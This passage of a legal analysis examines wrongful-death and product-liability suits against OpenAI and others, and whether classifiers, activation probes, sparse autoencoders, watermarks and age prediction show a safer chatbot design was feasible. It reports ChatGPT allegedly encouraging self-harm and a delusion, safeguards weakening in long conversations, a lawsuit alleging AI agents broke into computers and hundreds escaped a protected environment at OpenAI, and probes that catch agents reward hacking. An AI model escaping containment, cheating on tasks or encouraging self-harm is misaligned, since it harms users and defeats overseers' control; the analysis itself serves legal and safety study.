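By the lawyers' own account, OpenAI also told ChatGPT to refuse outright to produce sexual content involving minors or instructions for weapons, so it was not saving its firmest rules for requests that could get it sued. This weakens the accusation that the company protected publishers and neglected people, but it strengthens the case on capability, because it means that OpenAI was already imposing flat refusals for safety. In the same version of the rules, OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT "must not encourage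 or enable self-harm". OpenAI had therefore already adopted much of the narrower safeguard on paper, and the harder question is why ChatGPT did not follow the rule.

Part of the explanation may be the length of the conversations. The lawyers cite OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4o, the model that Adam used. The model handled self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers sent a single message, but 73.5% of the time over several rounds of conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Adam talked to ChatGPT for months and sent more than 300 messages on some days.

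Nobody has shown that ChatGPT's copyright refusals hold up better in long conversations than its self-harm safeguards do. The complaint's examples are single requests, which are the easy case for any safeguard. The Raines' comparison would be strong if ChatGPT still refused to print lyrics at the end of a months-long conversation in which its self-harm safeguards had given way, but it would lose most of its force if both kinds of refusal wore down. Experts could test this if OpenAI gives them access to the version Adam used.

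A classifier outside the chatbot may avoid some of the problem, since it can score the thousandth message the same way as the first. So the family's most promising alternative design is probably a modest one, in which a high score triggers a fixed response that the chatbot cannot override. The family says OpenAI already had all the parts for this design.

### The rule that OpenAI dropped

The Raines have better evidence that ChatGPT could have refused than its handling of requests for lyrics. From July 2022 until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for several kinds of inappropriate content, including self-harm, with a response such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines. Under the new ones, ChatGPT was to give people "a space" to feel heard and offer crisis resources, and "should not change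 or quit the conversation".

An earlier version of the maker's own product is about as close to the challenged product as an alternative design can get. In *Boatland*, Justice McGee ranked the defendant's actual use of a design as the strongest evidence that it was feasible. OpenAI had used its earlier rule for almost two years. Because that rule predates Adam's death, the limits on evidence of later repairs don't apply to it.

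However, the old rule was narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the lawyers describe. It defined self-harm as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, which would not obviously cover a frightened boy describing how he felt. It also required ChatGPT to refuse, not to end the conversation.

The fact that OpenAI once had the rule also doesn't prove that the rule was safer. A chatbot that answers every mention of suicide with "I can't answer that" might seriously harm people who are trying to tell someone for the first time. The Raines say that OpenAI made the change to keep users talking, while OpenAI could say that it wanted to stop turning people away. Internal documents could show which motive was real, or that both were. The lawyers, who don't yet have the documents, allege that OpenAI's data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises among users after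 the change. If such data exist, they would be stronger evidence than anything about lyrics, although the number of crises would also have grown because ChatGPT was gaining users.

### More than 100 referrals

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18 and forbid getting around the safeguards.

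The referrals make it harder to say that OpenAI had no safeguard for self-harm. They also raise a doubt about causation, because if 100 suggestions to get help made no difference, another might not have either. But they help the family on the question of detection. ChatGPT could only send Adam to a helpline when something in his messages triggered that reply, and by OpenAI's own count this happened more than 100 times. A crude trigger might be enough to produce a helpline number, so the referrals don't prove that OpenAI could tell a passing remark from a plan. Still, after giving that figure, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not pick out messages like Adam's.

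The next question is whether a company should keep repeating a response that isn't working. People would expect a school nurse who had given a pupil the same leaflet 100 times to try something else. OpenAI can reply that a nurse knows the pupil and can ring the parents, whereas in April 2025 ChatGPT had no parental controls for reaching them. OpenAI announced those controls after the Raines sued. The terms of use are a weaker defence, at least on age, if ChatGPT's memory did record that Adam was 16.

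The Raines are suing in California, so under *Barker* the burden of proof will shift to OpenAI if they show that its design caused Adam's death. OpenAI therefore has good reason to fight hardest over causation. If it loses on that point, the Raines could use the scores, the refusals and the abandoned rule to rebut its defence of the design.

### The rulings so far

Courts have said very little about this. The fullest ruling so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case against Character.AI that Megan Garcia brought in October 2024 over her son's suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Bloomberg Government reports that she rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, though she did so only at that early stage.

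Lawyers disagree about whether Conway decided that the app was a product. Morrison Foerster thinks she treated it as one where the claims concerned the app itself rather than its content. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. The two accounts are compatible if Conway accepted only that Garcia had pleaded enough about a product to continue. Her distinction would suit a claim about an unused detector better than a complaint about the wording of a particular reply, because a detector is a feature of the app. The parties settled in January 2026, before any ruling on the merits, so the case did not establish what Character.AI could have built.

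In California, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others on 3 February 2026 as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also halted all challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over, which delayed any decision on whether the Raines' theory is legally sound.

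That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers in August to lead the claimants' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by December. The reported rulings have been about how to organise the litigation. The court has not resolved duty, defect or causation in the Raines' case, according to Mondaq.

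OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. Judge Breyer accepted a similar argument about Uber's matching software when he compared it to a taxi dispatcher. If Schulman agrees, the families will no longer be able to rely on *Barker* and will have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They could still use the evidence about unused tools, which carries more weight in a negligence case.

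In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused OpenAI's request to pause a related lawsuit. The suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and that case is now in Schulman's group. Soelberg's estate filed the federal suit about three weeks later, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The refusal settles only when and where the parties will argue the case, but it means that a federal court could reach some of the common questions before Schulman does.

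### Do the newer suits make the same argument?

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 and sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, filed on his behalf, argues from unused capability as directly as the Raines do. One heading alleges that OpenAI had the tools to prevent the attempt and "chose not to use them". Under it, his lawyers write that the company will stop conversations to protect book publishers but not vulnerable users. They add that the moderation system's "existence and sophistication" establish that OpenAI could have identified and responded to interactions like his.

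That inference is premature, because a classifier that recognises a plain statement about suicide might well miss the same intention in religious language, or else flag many ordinary believers. Lines believed he was Jesus Christ, and he wrote about surrendering and coming home to God. His lawyers will need to show how the system classified his messages, as the Raines' lawyers have tried to do with Adam's.

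The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI can pass worrying conversations to trained people and even to the police. They cite an August 2025 post in which OpenAI said that it used human reviewers when users were planning to hurt others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This is a closer parallel than copyright. If the reviewers were already at work in March 2025, OpenAI had people reading flagged conversations to protect third parties, and would have to justify not using them to protect the user. Privacy is a respectable reason for not involving the police, but a less convincing one for not having a reviewer look at all.

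Lines also brings a claim of negligent undertaking, but only against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and it doesn't rely on the unused tools. He accuses Altman of taking over the safety testing of GPT-4o and cutting it from months to days.

A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn. If OpenAI's moderation system scored every message for violence, as the Raines allege, she could ask what scores his messages received. A high score would undermine OpenAI's claim that it could not have known, but would not establish that it had a duty to warn.

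The recent government suits rely much less on unused capability. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, from Arizona to West Virginia, sued OpenAI separately but with the same outside lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the complaints' primary charge as claiming that products were safe when they were harmful. The second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. A state can prove the first charge without showing that a safer chatbot was feasible, as New Mexico did against Meta. The second involves a missing safeguard, but the states could prove it even if OpenAI had never estimated anyone's age for business purposes.

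On the same day, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his death in April 2026. According to the San Francisco Focal, they allege that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services when he wrote about suicide. Mathias died a year after Adam, so his family can use any safeguard that OpenAI introduced in between as evidence of what the company was already able to do. OpenAI can respond that it had improved its safeguards by then, and the family will have to explain why the improved version was still not good enough.

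In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a San Francisco court for an injunction under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which broke into other organisations' computers without any human telling them to. Hundreds of them allegedly escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July, and the company did not find out until days later. This accuses OpenAI of poor monitoring, but to make it an argument from commercial capability, the groups would have to show that OpenAI was already watching its agents closely for some business purpose, such as billing customers or catching people who copy its models.

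## Which classifiers and interpretability tools do AI developers have, and which earn money?

The families' lawyers have had to describe OpenAI's tools mostly without inside information. AI developers' own research gives a better idea of what such tools can detect, how often they are wrong and what they cost to run. It also complicates the accusation that companies use them only to make money, because several of the best-documented tools already protect people, though more often from weapons or hacking than from self-harm.

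### Reading the conversation

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most direct way to monitor a chatbot is to have a second program read the conversation. That program can be a small model trained for the task, or a general chatbot instructed to look for, say, people planning a cyberattack.

A text classifier can look for almost anything that a person could recognise from the words. Its main drawback is that it has to process every conversation itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that checking everything with an equally capable model could double the cost of a service. Smaller classifiers cost less. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, tested smaller ones that added 23.7% to the computing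 needed to run the chatbot and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that it uses to predict the next one. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations instead of the words. To build one, researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations and look for a pattern that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

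Probes take little compute because the model has already produced the activations they use. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) worked out the compute required for one mid-sized open model. A linear probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on its design and the kind of conversation. Kramár's team tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe the team selected for further work, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

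| Error rate | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |

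The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful sentence in a prompt as long as several novels barely changes the result. The selected probe uses the highest-scoring short stretch instead. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the text classifier, Flash. When the team used Flash only for cases where the probe was uncertain, overall error was lower than with Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

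To set the threshold, the researchers gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. These weights apply to percentages, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a single missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false positives. The tenfold weight therefore doesn't show that Google minded annoying its customers more than it minded cyberattacks, though a lawyer could make it sound that way.

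Later probes have done better. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the AI company Reflection AI. With the threshold set to flag no more than 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text classifier caught 72.7%. It slowed the service by only 0.6% but needed an extra processor. However, an AI judge labelled the training and test data, so the 93.1% measures how often the probe agreed with that judge, which may have been wrong.

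### Naming what is inside, and changing it

A probe tests for something that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activity into thousands of features, and researchers try to name each one by looking at the text that activates it. One feature might respond to street addresses and another to flattery.

The autoencoder is a small network that converts the activations for a token into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, and then approximately rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few nonzero numbers, which pushes each number toward standing for one recognisable thing. A classifier can use these numbers, called features, as its input instead of the raw activations. This takes more computation than a plain probe, because the developer has to train the autoencoder and then run part of it on every token.

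Steering uses the same activity to change what the model does. While the model writes, software adds to or subtracts from the activations associated with a feature to strengthen or weaken the corresponding behaviour. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, from Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, describes the company's public demonstration, which let users steer one of Meta's models. Adjusting the activations takes almost no computing. Steering doesn't sort anything into categories, so it has no error rate like a classifier's. Developers have to test whether the behaviour changed as intended and whether anything else changed.

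Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* reports that when researchers steered a reasoning model's activations too strongly, the model sometimes stopped and corrected its course. Their working hypothesis is that the model implicitly detects its own incoherence. If that is right, a company could not rely on steering alone to keep such a model away from a dangerous subject.

The evidence for sparse autoencoders is mixed too. Several earlier studies found that classifiers built on their features usually did no better than plain probes, and that they performed worse on unfamiliar data. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on the method and made it a lower priority. That December the team wrote that most existing interpretability techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of AI agents working through long tasks (quoted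 in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

### Tools that earn money

Copyright filters are the clearest business use. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells a programming assistant, Copilot, that can check its suggestions against public code and hide any that match. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims if they keep such protections on, so the filter helps to sell the product. But like the imaginary lyrics scanner, the filter only matches text against a collection.

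The lyrics scanner may also have a real counterpart. Music publishers sued Anthropic, and in January 2025 it agreed with them to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing their lyrics. But these guardrails, like ChatGPT's copyright refusals, could come from training alone, so the agreement doesn't show that Anthropic had a program scanning every conversation.

Advertising systems come closer to interpreting what people mean. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its chatbot to choose the posts and advertisements they see, but that it would not target advertising using conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion and politics. To keep that promise, Meta needs some way of recognising such conversations. This is useful evidence that it can sort conversations by sensitive subject, but "health" also covers sore knees and diets.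 As with Yahoo's banners, advertising can tolerate more errors than protection can.

Goodfire's work for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, is the best-documented sale of an interpretability tool. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire could not train its detector on real customers' messages for privacy reasons, so it used artificial ones. Rakuten deployed classifiers based on a sparse autoencoder. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that these generalized better from artificial messages to real ones than other probes did.

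The detector reads the activity of a small language model that runs alongside the main one. Its score was 96% on a measure that combines how much personal data it finds with how often its alarms are right. When Goodfire simply asked the same small model to find the data, the score was 51%. Using a large chatbot with comparable accuracy would have cost between 10 and 500 times as much, according to the research account. (On its page for customers, Goodfire raises the lower figure to 15.)

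But Goodfire also trained a conventional model for the task. It was considerably smaller than the model being probed, found complete items of personal data just as well as the probes did, and was better at finding parts of them. Goodfire says that in some settings a customer should choose the conventional model. It argues that probes are more flexible, because a company that already has one can add others cheaply. So the Rakuten contract proves that interpretability can work in a commercial product, but not that the product needed it.

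The contract is also hard to classify as either commercial or protective. Goodfire earns money from it, Rakuten's customers get more privacy, and Rakuten lowers its risk of a leak. A claimant could not describe the arrangement as a company keeping a useful detector for itself.

Goodfire also sells more general tools. Its *Our Series B* describes a platform that it operates with customers to improve models and monitor them once they are in use. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* explains that the company removed features linked to dangerous content and malicious behaviour before releasing Ember, its service for reading and steering models. If Goodfire could label a feature well enough to remove it, it could in principle have monitored for the same feature in use, although a label good enough for deciding which features to remove may be too unreliable to trigger an alarm.

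Large developers see value in interpretability work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and traces the talks to OpenAI's efforts to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. A high price is evidence that buyers expect the technology to be useful, but it is very weak evidence that a particular probe can detect a particular danger.

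### Tools that protect

Anthropic's current classifiers screen for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger text classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply. During a trial on real conversations in December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false positive rate was below 0.05%.

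The system uses about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that ran one large classifier on everything. It uses 3.5% as much as the generation before that, which suggests that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the chatbot.

In a test on about 7,000 exchanges meant to obtain weapons information, around 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the best probe when it was used alone and set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. Testers of the full system found one serious gap in some 198,000 attempts.

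Google has put probes to detect cyberattacks into the public versions of Gemini, drawing on research by Kramár's team. The published error rates are for the research probes on test data, so a claimant would need Google's internal records to learn how the deployed probes perform.

OpenAI's age prediction is closer to the subject of the chatbot suits. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* announced that the company was developing a system to estimate whether a user was over or under 18, and said that ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that the rollout began on 20 January 2026, with the European Union to follow. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and patterns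 of use over time. If the model predicts that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT turns on protections against content such as graphic violence and depictions of self-harm. Adults misclassified as under 18 can confirm their age.

ChatGPT shows no advertisements on accounts that its age prediction system identifies as belonging to teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* adds that adults on the free service and the cheaper "Go" subscription may see them. This is nearly the reverse of what the states said about Meta's account matching.

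OpenAI still has a business interest in the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* calls it a necessary first step toward giving adults some of the content that ChatGPT had previously refused them. OpenAI loses advertising revenue and annoys a customer when it mistakes an adult on the free service for a teenager. If it mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager loses the protections, but OpenAI loses nothing immediately. A court would therefore want to know how OpenAI chose the threshold as well as how accurate the model is.

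### The watermark that OpenAI held back

A text watermark lets software recognise a chatbot's writing. A language model could reasonably choose any of several next words at most points in a sentence. The watermark uses a secret key to favour some of them slightly, and anyone with the key can check whether a text contains more of the favoured words than chance would explain. The method adds very little computing, but it needs a fairly long text and works poorly where there is only one right answer, as in a list of capital cities.

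In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's tool for watermarking and detecting ChatGPT's text had been ready for about a year. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% effective when there was enough text from ChatGPT. But in an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

OpenAI responded that the method was highly accurate but easy to defeat by having another program translate or reword the text. It also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language, and said it was still studying alternatives. Both concerns are reasonable, but the survey suggests that OpenAI probably had others.

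Google, by contrast, built the text version of its own watermark, SynthID, into Gemini and published the code for other developers. Its researchers reported in Nature in October 2024 that they had tried it on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. In May 2025 Google announced a detection website and said that SynthID, which also marks images, audio and video, had marked more than 10 billion items.

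Google's deployment is strong evidence that a watermark doesn't spoil a popular chatbot. OpenAI's point about rewording still applies, because SynthID also becomes less reliable when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text. In Europe, whether to watermark is no longer a purely commercial choice, because of the AI Act's marking rule.

### How often does a protective use really sit idle?

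None of these examples clearly shows a company making money from a tool that could also protect people but isn't used to do so. Copyright matching saves companies money, but it can't recognise a person in danger. Meta's sorting of conversations for advertising comes closest, but its announcement doesn't show that Meta leaves the same software unused for safety.

Companies that use a technology to protect people from one danger, and could perhaps use it against another, are easier to find than companies that use it only for money. Anthropic and Google have shown that they can run probes on a very large number of conversations at an acceptable cost. A claimant could ask either company why it had no equivalent for some other harm, but could not truthfully say that it used probes only for money. The Raines' suit is different because it alleges that OpenAI had moderation scores for the relevant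 danger, and it objects to what OpenAI did with them. OpenAI also had a working watermark, a protective tool that it withheld, apparently partly for commercial reasons, but the watermark never earned any money.

Many other tools are unfinished. Alfano and colleagues name three problems that keep probes from wide adoption: accuracy, finding where in a conversation the harm occurs, and fitting a probe into the software that runs the model. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for the third problem and explains that a commercial service processes pieces of many people's requests together, so it has to track which activations belong to whom. A researcher with one conversation on one computer does not have this problem.

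*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls safety monitoring a common production use of probes. Both accounts can be true, since a few large developers may use probes mainly for safety while most companies don't use them at all.

Some research tools may soon have both commercial and safety value. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent is cheating on its task, for example by copying a remembered answer instead of solving the problem. The probes caught cases that a monitor reading the agent's written reasoning had missed. Developers have a commercial reason to use them, because a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product. If developers use the probes in training but not once customers are using the model, the argument that a firm's profitable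 use of a technology proves a safer design was feasible would fit much better than it does now.

The public record probably makes protective uses look more common than they are, because companies have more reason to publish safety research than the error rates of the systems that choose advertisements. Only disclosure in a lawsuit or an investigation is likely to correct that impression.

The cost of extending a tool is easier to judge. Goodfire says that once a company is probing a model, it can add more probes with less training and a negligible increase in running costs. A developer with a weapons probe could therefore run one for suicidal intent with almost no extra computing. It would still need examples to train the probe on, tests on real conversations and a way to respond to alarms. Google's linear probe failed on very long prompts, which shows how much could go wrong without testing.

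## Would an unused classifier or interpretability tool meet the legal test?

An existing tool helps show that a safeguard was possible and affordable. It is weaker evidence that the safeguard would have prevented the injury and left the chatbot useful, or that omitting it was unreasonable. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on where the company was already using the tool. The chatbot family would have the best case if a suitable detector was already running in the app their son used. Their case would be weaker if the company sold the detector only to businesses, and weaker still if the detector existed only in research.

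### A filter already running in the app

Suppose the company sells advertising, and its advertisers don't want to appear next to conversations about suicide. The company runs a classifier on every conversation and shows no ads when the score is high. This filter would be much better evidence than the lyrics scanner, because it detects conversations about suicide in the product at issue. If it was running before the family's son died, they can prove that the company could detect at least some such conversations and could afford to score all of them.

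However, like Yahoo's banners, the filter can be wrong very often without causing the company problems. The family therefore needs expert evidence about how often the filter is wrong, which depends heavily on how rare suicidal users are.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. For a chatbot with 1 billion weekly users, the same share would be 1.5 million people. The table compares two false positive rates, assuming that the filter catches 90% of these people. All the error rates are assumptions and do not describe any real product.

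| Each week | 1% of other users wrongly flagged | 0.1% of other users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1.35 million | 1.35 million |
| False positives | 10 million | 1 million |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 57% |

At the 1% rate, most flags are wrong because people who show no signs of planning suicide outnumber those who do by more than 600 to one. Reaching the 0.1% rate would probably require a better classifier, since raising the threshold on the same one would miss more people at risk.

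An expert would also have to say whether an error rate applies to people or to messages. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages has nearly a 5% chance each week of flagging someone who sends 50 of them a week, assuming its errors are independent.

### What the company would do with a flag

A filter whose flags are right 12% of the time may be good enough for displaying a helpline number. Ten million people a week would see the number unnecessarily, but most would lose only a second or two. The same filter would be useless for calling the police, who would receive more than 11 million reports a week, nearly nine in ten of them mistaken. Even with the lower false positive rate, police could visit a million people a week because of a misread conversation. For 95% of the flags to be right, the company could wrongly flag no more than about 0.007% of other users, or one in 14,000.

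Human review would be less intrusive than a police visit, but expensive. If each reviewer works 40 hours a week and spends five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 23,600 reviewers at the 1% rate and 4,900 at the 0.1% rate. Its advertising filter proves that it can afford to scan conversations, but not to employ this many reviewers.

The company could also run a second, more careful classifier on the flagged conversations. If that discarded 95% of the false positives and only 5% of the correct flags, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 12% to 72%. This estimate is optimistic, because classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. But the option of a second check means the company can't end the argument just by pointing out that suicidal users are rare.

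The family therefore has to specify a response as well as a detector. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in 2025, proposed responses in their suit against OpenAI. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) lists the safer alternatives in their complaint, which include refusing or ending conversations about self-harm and a robust way to escalate a crisis. The parents also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about a handoff to a human and then continued the conversation itself. If that is right, something in the conversation triggered the message, but no human took over.

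Some responses fall between displaying a helpline number and calling the police. In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). A user whose conversation was flagged by mistake might only wait longer for an answer, so this response could be worthwhile even if most flags were wrong.

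Clinicians would have to testify about which responses help, and they may not agree. When mental health experts rated the chatbot's replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

The 0.15% estimate is evidence that OpenAI had some kind of detector by October 2025, since a footnote about errors mentions conversations "flagged by our system". But a company can estimate how many people are at risk without being able to identify them. If it knows that its filter catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, and the filter flags 1.13% of all users, it can calculate that about 0.15% are at risk without knowing which flags are right.

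OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that it had sometimes failed to block content because its classifier underestimated the severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. This helps a claimant show that the thresholds were adjustable, but it would not help with a message that scored zero, as Adam Raine's last photograph allegedly did.

If the family argued for a modest response, such as a helpline number and a refusal to discuss methods, the advertising filter would be good evidence that the safeguard was possible and affordable. False positives would do little damage to the product. The family would still need clinicians to testify that the response might have helped their son.

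### A probe that only businesses can buy

Suppose instead that the app has no such filter, but the company sells a probe for suicidal intent to clinics that run their own chatbots on its model. The sales are good evidence that the probe existed and that customers found it useful. If the app runs on the same model, the company might not have to retrain the probe. The price also gives the family a starting point for estimating the cost. Like Yahoo, the company would find it awkward to criticize the probe in court while its sales staff were praising it to customers.

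But the probe's performance at a clinic poorly predicts its performance in the app. If 10% of a clinic's users are at risk, and the probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 91% of its alarms will be correct. If the company puts the same probe in the app, where 0.15% of users are at risk, only 12% of its alarms will be correct. A clinic also has nurses to respond to the alarms. The family therefore needs an expert to test the probe on conversations from the app, and evidence of what responding to alarms would cost there.

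The company's contracts with the clinics could matter too. Tschider, a legal scholar, lists contractual limits on liability among the ways companies distance themselves from the harm their AI causes. If the contracts disclaimed the probe's accuracy, the company could cite the disclaimer when the family quoted its sales material.

The rule in *Scarangella* would not protect the company, because ordinary users never had the chance to decline the probe. The Volkswagen microbus is a better comparison, because users of the app might get more privacy in return for the lost protection. Some people don't want a company assessing their mental health. This argument would be much less convincing if the company were already analysing the same conversations to choose advertisements.

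### A prototype that nobody has deployed

The family's evidence is weakest if the probe exists only in a paper by the company's researchers. The paper would still be useful, and in Texas it could help show that the knowledge was "reasonably achievable" if it appeared before the company released the version their son used. But the family may not have a witness comparable to Carlos Osorio's. He won his table saw case by relying on a device that no major toolmaker had adopted, and the device's inventor testified for him.

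A published accuracy figure can be very misleading. Suppose the researchers tested their probe on equal numbers of suicidal and harmless conversations, and it caught 90% of the suicidal ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. About 99% of its alarms would be right in the test, but only 12% would be right in the app, where suicidal conversations are much rarer. An expert would also have to show that the probe worked on very long conversations, where Google's simple linear probe missed almost every harmful request. Another expert might have to show that engineers could have built it into a busy commercial service by the relevant date.

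Interpretability tools that label a model's features need further testing, because a feature labelled "suicide" may respond to the topic rather than the writer's intention. It could then be as active for a nurse's coursework on suicide as for a suicide note. If the family proposes steering the model away from dangerous replies, the family also has to show what else the steering would change.

Plaintiffs may have trouble finding independent experts. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent groups that test models for dangerous capabilities. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still have a financial stake in those companies. The groups also depend on the companies for access to the models. This is a bigger obstacle with a prototype than with a running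 filter, because the company's own logs and engineers can supply much of the evidence about a filter.

### Is the detector part of the chatbot's design?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the idea of an alternative design suits AI models. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, prefers negligence because developers do not design most of a model's behaviour. In the main stage of training, an automated process of trial and error sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If a model encourages self-harm and the developer tested it too little to notice, the real complaint is about the testing. Ramakrishnan argues that asking jurors to consider the cost of "an alternative design" would confuse them, or at best raise the issue indirectly, whereas under a negligence instruction they would consider what a reasonably careful developer would have done.

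Bryan Choi also favours negligence, and argues in Lawfare that courts can hear such claims against AI developers without waiting for legislation. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, is more confident that products liability can handle systems that learn and change. Sharkey thinks a claimant can cite choices about training data and testing in a products claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but worries that the focus on design will distort how jurors weigh those choices. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, point out that courts already question technical choices in product cases, and argue that they can do the same with machine learning in other kinds of case.

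Ramakrishnan's objection about training is much weaker when the missing safeguard is a classifier. Engineers deliberately choose a classifier, its threshold and the response it triggers, and they can add all of these without retraining the chatbot. A claimant can describe the change about as precisely as Ray Barker's expert described the outriggers on a loader.

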